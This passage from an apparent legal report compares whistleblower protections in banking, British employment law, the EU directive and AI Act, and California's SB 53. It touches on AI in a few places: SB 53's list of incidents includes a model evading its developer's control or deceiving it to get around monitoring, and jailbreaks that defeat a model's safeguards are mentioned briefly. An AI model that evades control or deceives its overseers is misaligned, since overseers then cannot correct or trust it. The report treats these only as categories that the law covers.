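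The inquiry did not cover the bank's wider risk controls, so it could not show whether HBOS was growing too fast. Before Moore complained, the FSA had commissioned a report from PwC, another accounting firm, which found that the bank needed to manage risk better. In December 2004 the FSA judged that HBOS had made good progress, but in June 2006 it warned the bank in a letter that its growth strategy posed risks to the whole group.

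On 1 October 2008 HBOS was nearly unable to pay its debts and asked the Bank of England for emergency funding, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators that replaced the FSA. Lloyds took over HBOS, and the combined group received £17 billion of public money.

Official reports later placed much of the blame where Moore had. The UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013) reports a parliamentary commission's estimate that losses in three divisions would have made HBOS insolvent even without its funding problems. Without that finding, the bank's collapse might have been attributed to the general panic. In 2015 a review by the FCA and the other new regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), held the board and senior managers ultimately responsible. According to Jones's *HBOS report* (2015), the review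 found that they had relied on continuous growth without proper regard to the risks. Comsure's *UK regulators report on the failure of HBOS Group* summarises another finding, that neither the board nor the bank's control functions had challenged the executives, although Moore, who had run one of those functions, had challenged them by his own account.

The FCA and PRA's *The failure of HBOS plc* also criticised the FSA for paying too little attention to the quality of the bank's loans and trusting senior managers and control staff too much. In a separate report, the barrister Andrew Green found that the FSA's enforcement investigations after the collapse had been unreasonably narrow (Corporate Law and Governance blog, 2015).

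These findings support Moore's warning about growth, but they don't establish why he lost his job. Kamakura's *A case study in risk management failure*, which reproduces his evidence, treats HBOS as a clear case of punishing the bearer of bad news. KPMG's finding suggests otherwise, though KPMG was the bank's auditor. Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of the FSA in 2009 and said the allegations had no substance. Moore objected that the committee had never cross-examined the people he accused, according to Insurance Times' *HBOS whistleblower claims Treasury evidence withheld*.

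HBOS did not clearly break the law by growing too fast. A bank can ruin itself with loans that are each legal, and Moore had no limit on growth to cite, whereas an aircraft engineer can cite the one-in-a-billion standard for catastrophic failures. Under section 806, he would have needed to argue that HBOS was deceiving its investors about the danger.

### A bank law without financial danger

Another statute, section 1831j of title 12 of the U.S. Code, protects American bank employees. Congress enacted it in 1989 to protect reports of possible violations of law, and in 1993 added the other categories from the law for federal employees, including gross mismanagement and danger to public health or safety. Its official text, *Depository institution employee protection remedy*, does not mention danger to a bank's solvency, its depositors or the financial system.

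The omission is strange in a banking law. A teller who reports a fire hazard in the vault can rely on the category for dangers to public health or safety, but a risk manager who reports that the bank could fail and cause other banks to fail can rely on it only if a court treats a banking crisis as such a danger. A banking crisis can damage people's health, but the harm is indirect, and the *Chambers* factors would make it hard to call the danger specific.

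The risk manager's best alternative is "gross mismanagement", but under the rule from White's case, that term excludes any policy whose legitimacy reasonable people could debate. HBOS's strategy was debatable in 2004, when the regulator thought the bank was making progress. Her position is worse if every large bank follows the same strategy, as banks often do before a crisis, because her employer can then call its conduct normal. Section 1831j also requires the mismanagement or danger to be "by" the bank or its staff, and a danger that arises from banks' dependence on one another may not be "by" any one of them.

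Regulators can act on a wider range of problems than employees can safely report. American banking agencies may order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice" even if it breaks no specific law, but section 1831j does not list such practices among the disclosures it protects. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reviews every report it receives from their staff, according to its *Whistleblower reporting for bank employees*. The agency would presumably want to read a warning like Moore's even if the law did not protect the person who sent it.

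Section 1831j also protects only reports made to a federal banking agency or the Attorney General. It does not cover warnings to an employee's own board, so it would not have protected Moore's warnings to the board of HBOS. He approached the FSA after the bank had told him to leave, so his approach could not have caused that decision.

The law is more lenient about the employee's state of mind. It does not mention reasonable belief, and it denies protection only to a person who knowingly or recklessly gives substantially false information or who deliberately took part in the violation. But "possible" appears only before "violation", so an employer could argue that mismanagement or danger must actually exist.

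British regulators have since adopted a much wider category. In 2016 the FCA and the PRA began to require banks, insurers and the largest investment firms to set up channels for "reportable concerns". The FCA's definition covers any person's concern about a firm's activities. Its examples include breaches of the firm's own policies and behaviour that harms, or is likely to harm, the firm's "reputation or financial well-being". Moore's warning about growth would fit easily, even if no law was broken and nobody's health was in danger. Because these are only examples, a warning that the firm is endangering other banks should fit too. Workers can also report a danger that no policy mentions, so a firm gains little by writing weak policies.

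But the rules protect the worker less than the broad definition suggests. They require the firm to accept her report and take reasonable steps to prevent retaliation, and regulators can punish a firm that doesn't. To get compensation if the firm dismisses her, she must rely on Britain's general whistleblowing statute, which has its own list of subjects and test of likelihood.

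## Good faith and likely danger in British and European law

British law may protect a worker in any industry who warns of a danger, even if the danger breaks no rule. This protection dates from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added sections to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. At first, the law protected workers only if they reported in good faith, which judges took to include their motive. Parliament changed that rule in 2013, so comparing British law before and after the change can show how a good-faith requirement affects a whistleblowing law.

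The scheme applies in England, Wales and Scotland. Under section 43B, the worker must disclose information that she reasonably believes "tends to show" one of these:

- a crime
- a failure to meet a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to someone's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of the above.

The health and safety item applies when a person's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". It sets no harm threshold, so danger to one person is enough. Financial danger is not on the list, so Paul Moore's warning that HBOS was growing too fast would have had to concern a likely breach of some legal obligation to qualify.

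### How a grudge could cost a worker her protection

The leading case on motive involved a small charity, the Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre, where Mrs Street became an administrator in 1989. She accused its manager of fraud involving a secret account and of travelling abroad during working time, according to *Blowing the whistle*, a note from the trade union law firm Thompsons. She refused to co-operate with an independent investigation, which cleared the manager and criticised her, according to Personnel Today's *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers Centre*. The centre dismissed her in January 2001.

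An employment tribunal rejected her claim because it found that personal antagonism had driven her allegations. The Court of Appeal agreed in July 2004. Lord Justice Auld accepted that the core meaning of "good faith" is honesty, but thought the term required more than that in a whistleblowing law. A worker who reasonably believed her report would still lose if her predominant motive was something other than putting a wrong right. The court endorsed an earlier judge's remark that Parliament had not meant to "allow grudges to be promoted".

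According to the summary of *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers’ Centre*, an angry worker could still act in good faith if he was "driven by his original concern to right or prevent a wrong", and a tribunal could find bad faith only if the ulterior motive was the main one. But tribunals then had to rank the motives of people who often had several. Workers who have reported a danger for months without result tend to dislike their managers, and an employer could use that dislike against them. The procedure also favoured employers. In *Meares v Medway Primary Care Trust* (2010), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that an employer need not give specific notice of an allegation of bad faith before the hearing, as long as the worker had a proper chance to answer the substance of it.

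The reasonable belief test already excludes reports that the worker has no good grounds to believe, so the motive test in *Street* made a difference only when the worker had good grounds. It therefore removed protection from the reports most likely to be worth reading. There were still reasons for the ruling, since people with grudges may exaggerate, and an employer has to go on managing a workplace where one employee is using the complaints procedure against another.

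Drafters in other countries who use "good faith" to mean honesty risk a court reading it as Auld did in *Street*. California's AI law uses the phrase in one of its provisions.

### The 2013 reform

Dame Janet Smith recommended in 2004 that Parliament drop the good faith requirement. She was the judge who led the inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients, and she thought the public had an interest in learning of a real danger whatever the whistleblower's motives.

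Ministers acted some years later, mainly to address a different problem. A 2001 tribunal ruling, *Parkins v Sodexho*, had let workers count a breach of their own employment contracts as a failure to meet a legal obligation, so a dispute over pay or hours could become a whistleblowing claim. The government proposed to protect only disclosures that the worker reasonably believed to be in the public interest. Critics objected that workers would then have to pass tests of both public interest and motive, and the government dropped the motive test.

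The official notes to the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* explain that, since June 2013, a lack of good faith no longer defeats a claim. The tribunal may consider it only when deciding what the employer must pay, and may cut the award by up to 25 per cent. A worker who made a report out of spite and would otherwise have received £100,000 now receives at least £75,000, whereas under *Street* she would have received nothing.

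The Court of Appeal interpreted the new public-interest test in 2017, in a case brought by a director of the estate agents Chestertons. He had alleged that the firm was misstating its accounts to reduce the commission of about a hundred managers, including him. Devereux Chambers' *Long Awaited Court of Appeal decision considers ‘public interest’ test in whistleblowing* explains that Lord Justice Underhill held that a worker's reasons for reporting are not strictly relevant. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, but a tribunal should not substitute its own view, since more than one view may be reasonable. The test mostly affects people with complaints about their own jobs, and a worker who warns of mass casualties will hardly ever fail it.

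Critics of the compromise complained that adding "public interest" gave employers a new phrase to litigate, and that keeping the 25 per cent reduction gave them a reason to go on asking whistleblowers about their grudges. Both complaints have some support. A review the government published in July 2025 found uncertainty about "reasonable belief" and "public interest", according to the employment law firm BDBF's *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review highlighting areas for future reform*. Tribunals also still sometimes consider motive when they decide liability. Elena Bibescu raised concerns with her employer on 8 June 2020 and lost her job three days later. The tribunal that heard her claim concentrated on her motive and on whether the events she described had happened, though neither is a condition under section 43B. Solicitors Journal's *Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited*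 reports that the appeal judges found this to be a mistake but upheld the finding that her employer had dismissed her for poor performance.

### What "likely" means

Section 43B protects predictions as well as reports of things that have already happened, but the prediction must be that something is "likely". In *Kraus v Penna*, a consultant had advised a client that its planned job cuts could breach employment law. The Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled against him in November 2003, holding that "likely" requires "more than a possibility or a risk", in the words of the Law Gazette's *Public interest disclosures*. The information had to tend to show that a breach was more probable than not, according to Personnel Today's *This week's case round-up*.

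The judges also held that the legal obligation had to exist, so a worker who was wrong about the law was not protected, however reasonable her belief. The Court of Appeal rejected this in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007). Babula had reported a fellow lecturer's comments, which the tribunal classed as incitement to religious hatred. Personnel Today notes that there was no such offence at the time. Under the new rule, as the barrister Daniel Barnett (2007) summarises it in *Whistleblowing Kraus v Penna*, a worker needs only a reasonable belief that the crime or obligation exists. *Babula* did not change the *Kraus* ruling on the meaning of "likely".

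A later House of Lords judgment, *SCA Packaging v Boyle* (2009), makes that part of *Kraus* look doubtful. The case concerned a disability discrimination Act that asked whether an impairment was "likely" to recur, and the Lords read "likely" to mean "could well happen". Thompsons' *SCA Packaging Ltd v Boyle* quotes their reasoning, which separates predictions from findings about the past. A court can weigh evidence and decide that something probably happened, but with predictions, "who can say whether something is more than a 50/50 chance?" But people decide all the time whether a risk deserves sensible precautions.

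That reasoning fits a warning about catastrophe well. But *Boyle* interpreted a different Act with a different purpose, and an employer can still rely on *Kraus*. A safety tester would be unwise to assume that a tribunal will prefer the more generous reading.

### Whether a 2 per cent risk endangers anyone now

She may not need *Boyle*, because *Kraus* was about a likely breach of a legal obligation. The danger category also covers health or safety that "is being" endangered, and "likely" doesn't apply to the present tense. Suppose a company has released a model that gives usable instructions for a biological weapon, and the chance of someone using them to kill people in the next year is 2 per cent. Deaths are not more probable than not, but people may still be in danger today.

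The wording of section 43B supports this view. The test for the environment is whether it has been or is likely to be "damaged", but for people the word is "endangered". Parliament could have written "harmed" or "injured" if it had wanted the worker to predict casualties. The past tense also supports this reading, because a person who has been endangered may not have been hurt.

In 1983 a British ferry, the *Pride of Free Enterprise*, sailed from Dover with its bow doors open and arrived safely. In March 1987 its sister ship, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. A crew member who reported the first voyage would have described passengers whose safety "has been" endangered, even though the chance of a disaster on any one such voyage may have been well below 50%.

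English criminal law has treated risk similarly. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London under the Health and Safety at Work Act for exposing the public to risks from legionella bacteria, which it had let grow in a cooling system. The prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had breathed the bacteria in, because a possibility of danger was enough. The Act covers exposure to "risks" rather than likely danger, so the case is only an analogy for whistleblowing law, but it shows judges treating exposure as a wrong separate from injury.

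The outcome therefore depends on what has to be probable:

| How a tribunal reads the danger category | What must be more probable than not | Result for a 2 per cent risk of mass deaths |
|---|---|---|
| "Endangered" means that harm will follow | The deaths | No protection |
| "Endangered" means exposed to a danger, and the model is already public | Nothing, since the danger exists now | Protection, if 2 per cent is enough to count as danger |
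| "Endangered" means exposed to a danger, and the company plans a release | The release | Protection if release is probable and 2 per cent is enough |

The middle reading seems best, but it leaves open how small a danger can be, and no reported decision sets a minimum. Every car on the road exposes someone to a little danger, and a tribunal would presumably refuse to protect a report that a model raises the risk of death by one in a billion. To exclude such reports, it could ask whether the danger is real or fanciful. It could also consider severity, since people would call a 2 per cent chance of death dangerous but not a 2 per cent chance of a bruise.

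The present tense is less useful to a researcher who is worried about a model her company hasn't built yet. That model isn't endangering anyone now, so she must rely on "is likely to be endangered". Under *Kraus*, she would have to believe, on reasonable grounds, that her company is more likely than not to build and use a model that puts people at risk.

### An "exceptionally serious failure"

In British law, the test a worker must meet depends on whom she tells. If she tells her employer, she needs only to satisfy section 43B. If she tells an official body named by the government, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that body's remit. *Whistleblowing and whistleblowers*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, explains that the regulator can receive such reports but has no role in enforcing whistleblowing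 law.

Wider disclosure, for example to a newspaper, is harder to protect. Under section 43G, the worker must not be acting for personal gain, and going public must be reasonable in all the circumstances. She must also have already raised substantially the same matter with her employer or the official body, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. In *Goode v Marks & Spencer Plc* (2010), an employee complained to his line manager and then contacted *The Times*. He lost in the Employment Appeal Tribunal partly because what he gave the newspaper was not substantially what he had told the manager.

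Section 43H drops these preliminary steps if the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature". The worker can then go straight to the press if she reasonably believes that her information is substantially true, if she isn't seeking personal gain, and if the disclosure is reasonable, which depends particularly on whom she tells. She takes a greater risk here than elsewhere in the Act because the failure must actually be exceptionally serious. A tribunal can decide after she has spoken that it wasn't, even if she reasonably believed it was.

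Section 43H can protect a warning to the press about an exceptionally serious danger, but only if the warning already meets the definition in section 43B. Under the strict reading of "likely", an 80 per cent chance of 60 deaths would meet that definition, and the tribunal would then consider whether the danger was exceptionally serious. A 2 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths would not meet it, so the tribunal would never consider how serious it was.

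Section 43J also voids any part of an agreement that bars a worker from making a protected disclosure, which would limit the kind of exit terms that OpenAI used until 2024. Under section 43B, a worker is not protected if disclosing the information is a crime. An official who told a reporter that the government was cancelling air marshals' missions, as Robert MacLean did in the United States, might therefore lose in Britain if the leak was a crime there, even if lives were at stake.

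### Reform in 2025 and 2026

Since 6 April 2026, section 43B has listed sexual harassment as its own category. Before that, a worker had to report it under an existing category, such as danger to health and safety, as the government's *Your Whistleblowing Protections* explains. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made the change, and the other tests, including reasonable belief and public interest, still apply, according to the law firm Brabners' *Whistleblowing sexual harassment a new era of protection from April 2026*. The same argument would support naming catastrophic risk, because even though a general danger category may well cover it already, a worker who has to decide within days whether to report needs to know that it does.

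The people consulted for the 2025 review suggested reversing the burden of proof and dealing with an "apparent need to raise perfect concerns", according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Appendices A to K Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework*. On 12 October 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade opened a consultation on reforming the framework, *Whistleblowing* (2026), which closes on 8 January 2027. It also proposes letting the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major economic crime, pay people for information.

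In *'Moral hazard'*, Ward-Brennan (2026) reports lawyers' warnings that such rewards could backfire. Paying for reports would depart sharply from *Street*, since the state would be offering the informant a selfish motive. It would not conflict with the ban on personal gain in sections 43G and 43H, because under the Act tribunals must disregard rewards provided for by statute. But the scheme is for economic crime, so it would not help a tester whose warning concerns a lawful release.

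### The European directive

The European Union adopted its own rules, Directive 2019/1937, in 2019. A directive sets out what member states must achieve through their own laws, and they had until December 2021 to comply with this one. Britain had left the EU by then, so it did not have to comply.

The directive treats the worker's state of mind more simply than British law does. She needs "reasonable grounds to believe" that her information was true when she reported it and that it fell within the directive's scope. The preamble says that her motives should be irrelevant, and nothing in the directive lets a court reduce her compensation because she held a grudge. People who knowingly report false information get no protection and may face penalties. Once a worker shows that she suffered a detriment after reporting, the court presumes that the report caused it unless the employer proves otherwise.

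The directive has a narrower scope, protecting reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, transport safety, nuclear safety, public health, financial services and data protection. It has no category for danger. It also covers potential breaches, but only those that are "very likely to occur". As in American aviation law, this standard applies to the likelihood of the breach rather than the harm, although its wording sounds even stricter than *Kraus*.

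Danger matters only under Article 15 of the directive, which covers public disclosure. A worker who wants to go to the press must normally report to the authorities first and give them time to act, usually three months, or up to six in justified cases. She can skip this step if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". The directive's examples are an emergency and "a risk of irreversible damage". She can also skip it if reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing.

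This wording gives more protection to warnings about unlikely disasters than it first appears to. The danger can be "imminent" or "manifest", so one that is plain to see doesn't have to be close. The example of irreversible damage, which a pandemic would cause, requires only a risk and doesn't specify how large it must be. The worker's belief also counts, whereas under section 43H the tribunal decides how serious the matter is. But Article 15 applies only to dangerous breaches, so a worker who knows of a terrible danger but no breach cannot use it or the directive's other channels.

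### The AI Act and systemic risk

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 extends the directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not propose changing Article 87. Workers still have to sue under national law, and a country whose statute lists the EU laws it covers may need to add the AI Act.

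The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. People can report in any official EU language and remain anonymous even when they answer follow-up questions. For the first eight months, users had confidentiality but not the directive's protection from retaliation, unless their report also concerned a field the directive already covered.

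For the largest models, the EU AI Act comes close to making danger itself a breach. It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example through the many products that other companies build on one model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or level of probability. The preamble's examples include major accidents and lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons.

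The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold common in American statutes on advanced AI. Article 55 requires a company that provides such a model to test it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The bioweapon tester can therefore present her warning as a report of a breach. If the model gives usable instructions after a little jailbreaking and the company releases it in Europe anyway, she can report that the company has failed to mitigate a systemic risk, without having to predict a pandemic or estimate the number of victims. Walter Tamosaitis was in a similar position at Hanford, where he could complain of too little testing because the builders had to show that their design was safe.

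The duty to mitigate is vague, though, and a company can argue that it did enough. Many providers rely on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under the code, a company writes its own safety framework and decides in advance which risks it will accept. A worker who thinks the accepted level of risk is reckless may find that her employer has followed its framework exactly. She would then have to argue that the framework itself falls short of Article 55, which is harder to prove than a missed test. Bullock and Arnold object that protecting only reports of company policy breaches rewards weak policies, and their objection has some force here too.

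### A serious risk that breaches no duty

The Act does not cover some grave risks, because it does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, or to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A researcher who sees a dangerous model in the laboratory could report a future breach if she has grounds to think the company will very likely release the model in Europe without adequate safeguards. If the company plans to keep the model for its own use, it is debatable whether the Act's duties apply, and so whether there is any breach to report.

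The directive offers one way around this problem, because its definition of a breach includes lawful conduct that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules. The AI Act's purposes include a high level of protection for health and safety, so a worker could argue that a company defeats that purpose by moving its most dangerous uses of a model outside the Act's reach. She might be right, but judges narrowed the similar catch-all clause in American nuclear law for decades, and she would be risking her job on the argument.

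The code of practice goes further in one respect. Under the code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, even if no one has broken a rule. But the code is voluntary and does not itself give workers a right to compensation if their employer ignores this part of it.

National law may protect an employee more than the directive does, because the directive sets only a minimum. France protects people who report a threat or harm to the general interest, which is a very broad category. French law still requires good faith, but its employment judges have generally found bad faith only where the worker knew that her allegation was false, so the requirement is much less of an obstacle than it was in *Street*. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 copies the British wording on health or safety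 that "is being" endangered and adds that the worker's motivation does not affect whether her disclosure is protected. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have offices in Dublin. An employee there can report a dangerous model even if it breaches no duty under the AI Act, while a colleague in a country that adopted only the directive's minimum must first find a rule that the model breaks.

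## California's fifty-person threshold for AI risks

California's SB 53 uses a number of casualties to define a category of disclosure, which the older whistleblowing laws do not do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and its whistleblower provisions, sections 1107 and 1107.1 of the Labor Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to frontier developers, companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

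Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who reports a breach of the transparency rules that SB 53 imposed on the same companies, or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. She needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows the breach or danger. She can tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The section does not protect her if she goes to the press.

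### Seven things to believe

The definition of catastrophic risk in section 1107, which FindLaw reproduces, is mostly one long sentence. Broken into parts, with the danger requirement from section 1107.1 added at the end, it gives the worker seven conditions to meet:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. The company's development, storage, use or deployment of the model will "materially contribute" to the harm.
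3. The harm is large enough: either it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or it destroys or damages property at a cost of over $1 billion.
4. The harm arises from "a single incident".
5. In that incident, the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.
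6. No exclusion applies. The law leaves out risks from information that people can already get in much the same form without an AI model, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software to which the model did not materially contribute.
7. The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety as a result.

Take the tester who found that a new model helps with biological weapons, and suppose that her employer is about to release it.

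The risk is foreseeable, since her own test revealed it. It is harder to say whether the risk is material, because section 1107 doesn't define "material" or set a minimum probability. That omission helps her in one respect, because a 2 per cent chance of mass death can be material in ordinary English, whereas "likely" in British law may mean a chance above 50 per cent. A comparable financial risk would also be material under the Supreme Court's balancing test for investors.

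The company can argue that the model did not contribute materially because a determined terrorist would have succeeded without it. The whistleblower's best answer would be an experiment in which novices got much further with the model than with a search engine.

An employee knows least about the number of casualties, even though it looks like the clearest condition. She only has to believe that there is a material risk of an attack hurting more than 50 people, not that an attack would probably hurt that many. Suppose she thinks that a toxin attack would most likely hurt 40 people but has a one in four chance of hurting more than 50. She may still qualify for protection. If the chance of any such attack is 2 per cent, the chance of one that hurts more than 50 people is 0.5 per cent, and a court would have to decide whether that is material.

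An outbreak that starts with one release of a virus is presumably a single incident, however far it spreads. But if a model helped twenty people poison ten victims each, it would contribute to 200 casualties in twenty incidents, none of them large enough to meet the threshold. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a worker might therefore be unable to report a risk of hundreds of deaths.

The route is her easiest condition. She has watched the model give the help, and the company can dispute only whether it was "expert-level".

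The company will also say that the same facts are in textbooks and journals. The whistleblower can cite the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, which explains that a search engine may lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can put it together and guide the user through the work. The company also cannot use the exclusion for publicly available information by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers, because the public source must be something other than an AI model of this kind.

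The last condition reverses the order of the adjectives in the federal employees' "substantial and specific danger". If California judges borrow the federal factors along with the words, the improbability of a disaster will count against the whistleblower even though she has already shown that the risk is material. The condition also makes the property threshold much less useful. A model that could steal $2 billion without hurting anyone may pose a catastrophic risk, but the theft would be hard to call a danger to public health or safety.

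The table gives invented figures for how confident she might be. Each figure in the middle column assumes the conditions above it are met.

| Condition | Her confidence in this one | Her confidence in all so far |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable and material risk | 80 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Material contribution | 85 per cent | 68 per cent |
| More than 50 casualties | 80 per cent | 54 per cent |
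| Single incident | 95 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Named route | 95 per cent | 49 per cent |
| No exclusion | 80 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Specific and substantial danger | 75 per cent | 29 per cent |

She thinks that each condition is probably met but that the definition as a whole probably isn't. A judge who took the conditions one at a time would find that she had good grounds for each, but one who asked whether she could reasonably believe that all seven were met might rule against her. "Reasonable cause" need not mean better than even odds, and the first approach suits a law meant to encourage warnings. But the statute doesn't settle which approach applies, and she has to decide whether to report before any judge rules on it.

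### Who is a covered employee

Only covered employees can use the catastrophic-risk category. The law defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and it lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or property damage
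- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The list of incidents determines who is covered and what companies must report to the state, but it does not limit what a covered employee may say. A tester whose job is to prevent such incidents can report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. Some readers have concluded that the worker must wait for harm, because the first three incidents on the list involve harm that has already happened. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation that investigated the law in December 2025, reported that it protects warnings before any harm only if they predict a catastrophe, but misleadingly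 marked it "Not protected" in a table comparing laws on early warnings.

It is less clear who else has that job. The Institute for Law & AI points out that anyone working on information security helps protect the model's weights, so a broad reading could cover a large share of a company's staff. A narrow reading would cover only people who work on catastrophic risk. The tester qualifies on either reading, but a product engineer who comes across her results might not.

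A tester who works for an outside contractor doesn't qualify, although AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The employer must also be a frontier developer. In January 2026 the Institute could name only two that were publicly known, OpenAI and xAI, though others have probably passed the computing threshold since.

### Reporting a breach instead

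An employee who is not covered can still report violations under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblowing statute, and SB 53 added rules whose violation she can report. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must also notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that her company has broken one of these rules can report it to a government agency or a manager.

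Suppose the company promises in its framework not to release a model until two independent safeguards stop it from helping with biological weapons. The tester finds that one jailbreak defeats both, and the company releases the model anyway. She can compare the framework with what happened and report that the company broke it. She doesn't need to judge how many people an attack would hurt, or whether their injuries would arise from a single incident. The aircraft engineer with the faulty valve didn't have to predict the harm either.

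A misleading statement can be just as easy to identify. If the company has told the public that the model refuses such requests, the tester's results contradict that claim. But the law excuses a statement the company made in good faith if it was reasonable in the circumstances, so the company will ask what its managers knew at the time.

This approach is weak because companies write their own frameworks. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires companies to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Bullock and Arnold warned that staff have little to report if their company promises little. The danger category therefore matters most at companies with vague frameworks and at smaller frontier developers, which don't need a framework.

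California's definition also covers risks that arise earlier than those covered by the EU's AI Act, because it includes risks from a model's development and storage as well as its use. A researcher who sees a dangerous model in the laboratory doesn't have to show that her company will release it.

### Two tests of belief

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report problems anonymously inside the company. Under section 1107.1, as published by FindLaw, a covered employee may use this channel if she "believes in good faith" that her information indicates a danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the transparency rules. The company must update her every month on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any she accuses.

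The ban on retaliation uses the stricter test of reasonable cause. Suppose an engineer on the company's incident-response team, who is a covered employee, hears from a friend in testing that the next model gave someone a workable recipe for a nerve agent. The friend refuses to say more. The engineer has not seen the results, but she sincerely believes her friend and files an anonymous report. Only four people could have heard about the test, so her manager works out that she wrote the report and fires her.

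She was entitled to use the channel because she was honest. To win a retaliation claim under section 1107.1, however, she must show that a remark over lunch gave her reasonable cause to believe in a risk that meets the statute's definition of catastrophic, including its casualty threshold and single-incident requirement, and she will probably fail. Section 1102.5 doesn't help her, since it also requires reasonable cause and she has no violation to point to. The Institute for Law & AI describes the same gap and adds that the law doesn't expressly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

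There is a case for having two tests, because an anonymous report leads to an inquiry, while a retaliation claim can lead to a lawsuit. It makes sense to demand less of a worker who only wants the company to investigate. But the law may not protect a worker for making a report it encourages her to make, and she could easily miss the difference between the two phrases. The good-faith test also does little to screen reports, because a company can't examine an anonymous reporter's motives.

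The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, had seen an early draft of the bill. In *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, it asked legislators to protect all good-faith reports, even if the risk later turned out to be below the threshold. A more modest fix would forbid retaliation for any report through the internal channel unless the employee knew it was false. An employee who made an honest mistake would then keep her job, and the company would lose only the right to punish her for it.

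### How the wording changed

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models take safety precautions and submit to audits. It would also have protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" or that the developer was breaking certain of the bill's requirements. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whatever their use, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

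SB 53 began as a much narrower bill, with whistleblower protection near its centre. Its sponsors argued that hazards in established industries usually break some existing law, while dangerous conduct at a nearly unregulated AI company might not, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The bill already had the two tests of belief in March 2025, so they did not result from bargaining at the end. Other parts changed a good deal:

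| Version | Whom it protected | Harm threshold | What a danger report had to concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Employees | More than 100 people or $1 billion | A "critical risk" that the company's activities "will result in" the harm |
| July 2025 | Employees and contractors | More than 100 people or $1 billion | A catastrophic risk arising from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
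| September 2025, enacted | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | More than 50 people or $1 billion | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, in a single incident |

Lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 probably matters little, though it is the most visible change in workers' favour. It helps only when an incident might hurt between 51 and 100 people and has no material chance of hurting more, and few attacks with biological weapons would be so predictable. By July, legislators had changed "result in" to "materially contribute", which should help more workers because an AI company will rarely be the only cause of an attack.

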